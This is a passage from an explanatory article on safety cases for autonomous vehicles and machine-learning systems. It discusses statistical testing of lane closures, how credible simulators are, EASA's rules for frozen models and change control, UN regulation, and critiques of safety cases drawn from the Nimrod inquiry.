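The number of closures per mile depends on road crews and traffic, so it stays valid after a software update. If there is one closure every 2,000 freeway miles, a limit of one entry per million miles allows one entry per 500 closures. The 3/n rule then requires 1,500 closures without an entry, the number expected in three million miles of driving. Engineers can record those closures and test every new release on them within days. They can also simulate the same closures in rain, at night or with half the cones knocked over.

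Simulated results are useful evidence only to the extent that the simulator resembles the road. If one real closure in ten involves something the simulator does not reproduce, such as glare on wet cones, the new software could fail at all of those closures and still pass every simulated test. The true failure rate would be 10 percent, or 50 times the limit, and more simulated closures of the same kind would not reveal it. The UN rules therefore require the manufacturer to show that its simulation tools are credible and to understand their limits.

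Closed-course tests are one way to check the simulator. The operator can stage 60 closures, recreate each in the simulator and compare when the car first reacts. Sixty runs without a failure would alone only support a claim that the failure rate is below 5 percent, but they use real sensors and real cones, and any mismatch shows where the simulator is wrong. Together these methods can justify a limited reopening, in which a few cars gather real miles on the freeway while the others stay off it.

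### Frozen models in aviation

Aviation allows fewer updates. EASA's guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one, but only if the model has finished learning before approval. This excludes aircraft systems that continue to learn in service. The developer must define the ODD of both the whole system and the learned component, monitor whether inputs stay within the component's ODD during operation, and record the data needed to reassess safety later. The air traffic tool that switches to conservative models outside its covered subsets is one application of this approach.

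In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposal to turn this guidance into formal specifications. It covers monitoring the ODD and controlling changes to a learned model. Retraining would then fall under existing rules, because European law already requires approval for changes to a certified aircraft design. EASA approves major changes, while a company with the right authorisation can approve minor ones. Who can approve a retrained model therefore depends on how the change is classified. Even a small retraining might count as major, because changing a few weights can substantially alter a network's behaviour.

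The school bus fault shows the drawbacks of each approach. An aviation-style review might have caught the fault in the August release before it reached the fleet, but only if the reviewers had tested a car waiting beside a bus. The review would probably also have delayed the correction, which Waymo installed in every car in 12 days. Aviation has procedures for speeding up urgent fixes, but a rushed fix is more likely to contain a mistake.

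The comparison is limited because airspeed and altitude are easy to measure, whereas software has to recognise a closed lane. A pilot or controller can also take over from the systems that the guidance covers. The part worth copying for driverless cars is the control of changes, in which each release comes with a statement of which claims it could affect and which evidence the developer has produced again.

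The UN rules may move in a different direction. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, under which authorities would examine how a manufacturer controls its data, models and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one advantage is that manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update. This suits companies that release software every few weeks, but almost everything would then depend on the manufacturer's own judgement of what a change might affect.

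### Who tries to prove the case wrong

Critics of safety cases object that a developer writes the case to show that its product is safe, so it will tend to look for supporting evidence. They also object that the document is usually confidential, so nobody else can look for evidence against it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that trying to show a system is safe invites confirmation bias, and that analysts should try to show how it could be unsafe.

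The British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod lends the objection some support. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

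Supporters reply that independent assessment is the remedy, and both UL 4600 and the UN rules provide for it. It helps, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser who failed to challenge it. An assessor who depends on the developer for fees and information may not question the developer closely. UL 4600 even allows the assessor to work for the developer, if the organisation protects the assessor's independence. The authority that grants a UN approval is in a stronger position, since it can demand more tests and refuse approval. It still needs people who understand the software well enough to know which tests to demand.

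Some companies have published the frameworks behind their safety cases. Waymo's, published in 2023, describes how the company divides hazards into types, gathers evidence for each and assesses whether the resulting argument is credible. Outsiders can use it to check whether a subject is missing, but not whether the evidence supports the claims, because it leaves out the test results and most of the thresholds. A road worker could not have used it to find out how often the cars entered closed lanes.

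Because SMIRK was published in full, anyone can compare its written requirement for image sequences with the looser limit in its results. A company may not want to publish a complete safety case, because it would reveal the company's designs to competitors and possibly its weaknesses to attackers.

As a compromise, the developer could publish its main claims, indicator thresholds, measured values and each breach. This would reveal little about the software, and a threshold announced in advance is hard to adjust after poor results. Publication would also address part of the bias, because the developer would have to state beforehand what observation would prove its claims wrong. Independent records would make the figures harder to dispute, as the cameras on Austin's school buses did.

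Regulators will also have to learn to use this material. Britain has pointed out that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them and some assessments with no matching requirement. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the motoring federation FIA, welcomes the rules but cautions against treating them as a final validation of the technology. That caution is reasonable because no manufacturer has yet submitted a safety case under the regulation, and no authority has yet had to decide what to do when an assumption in a safety case fails.
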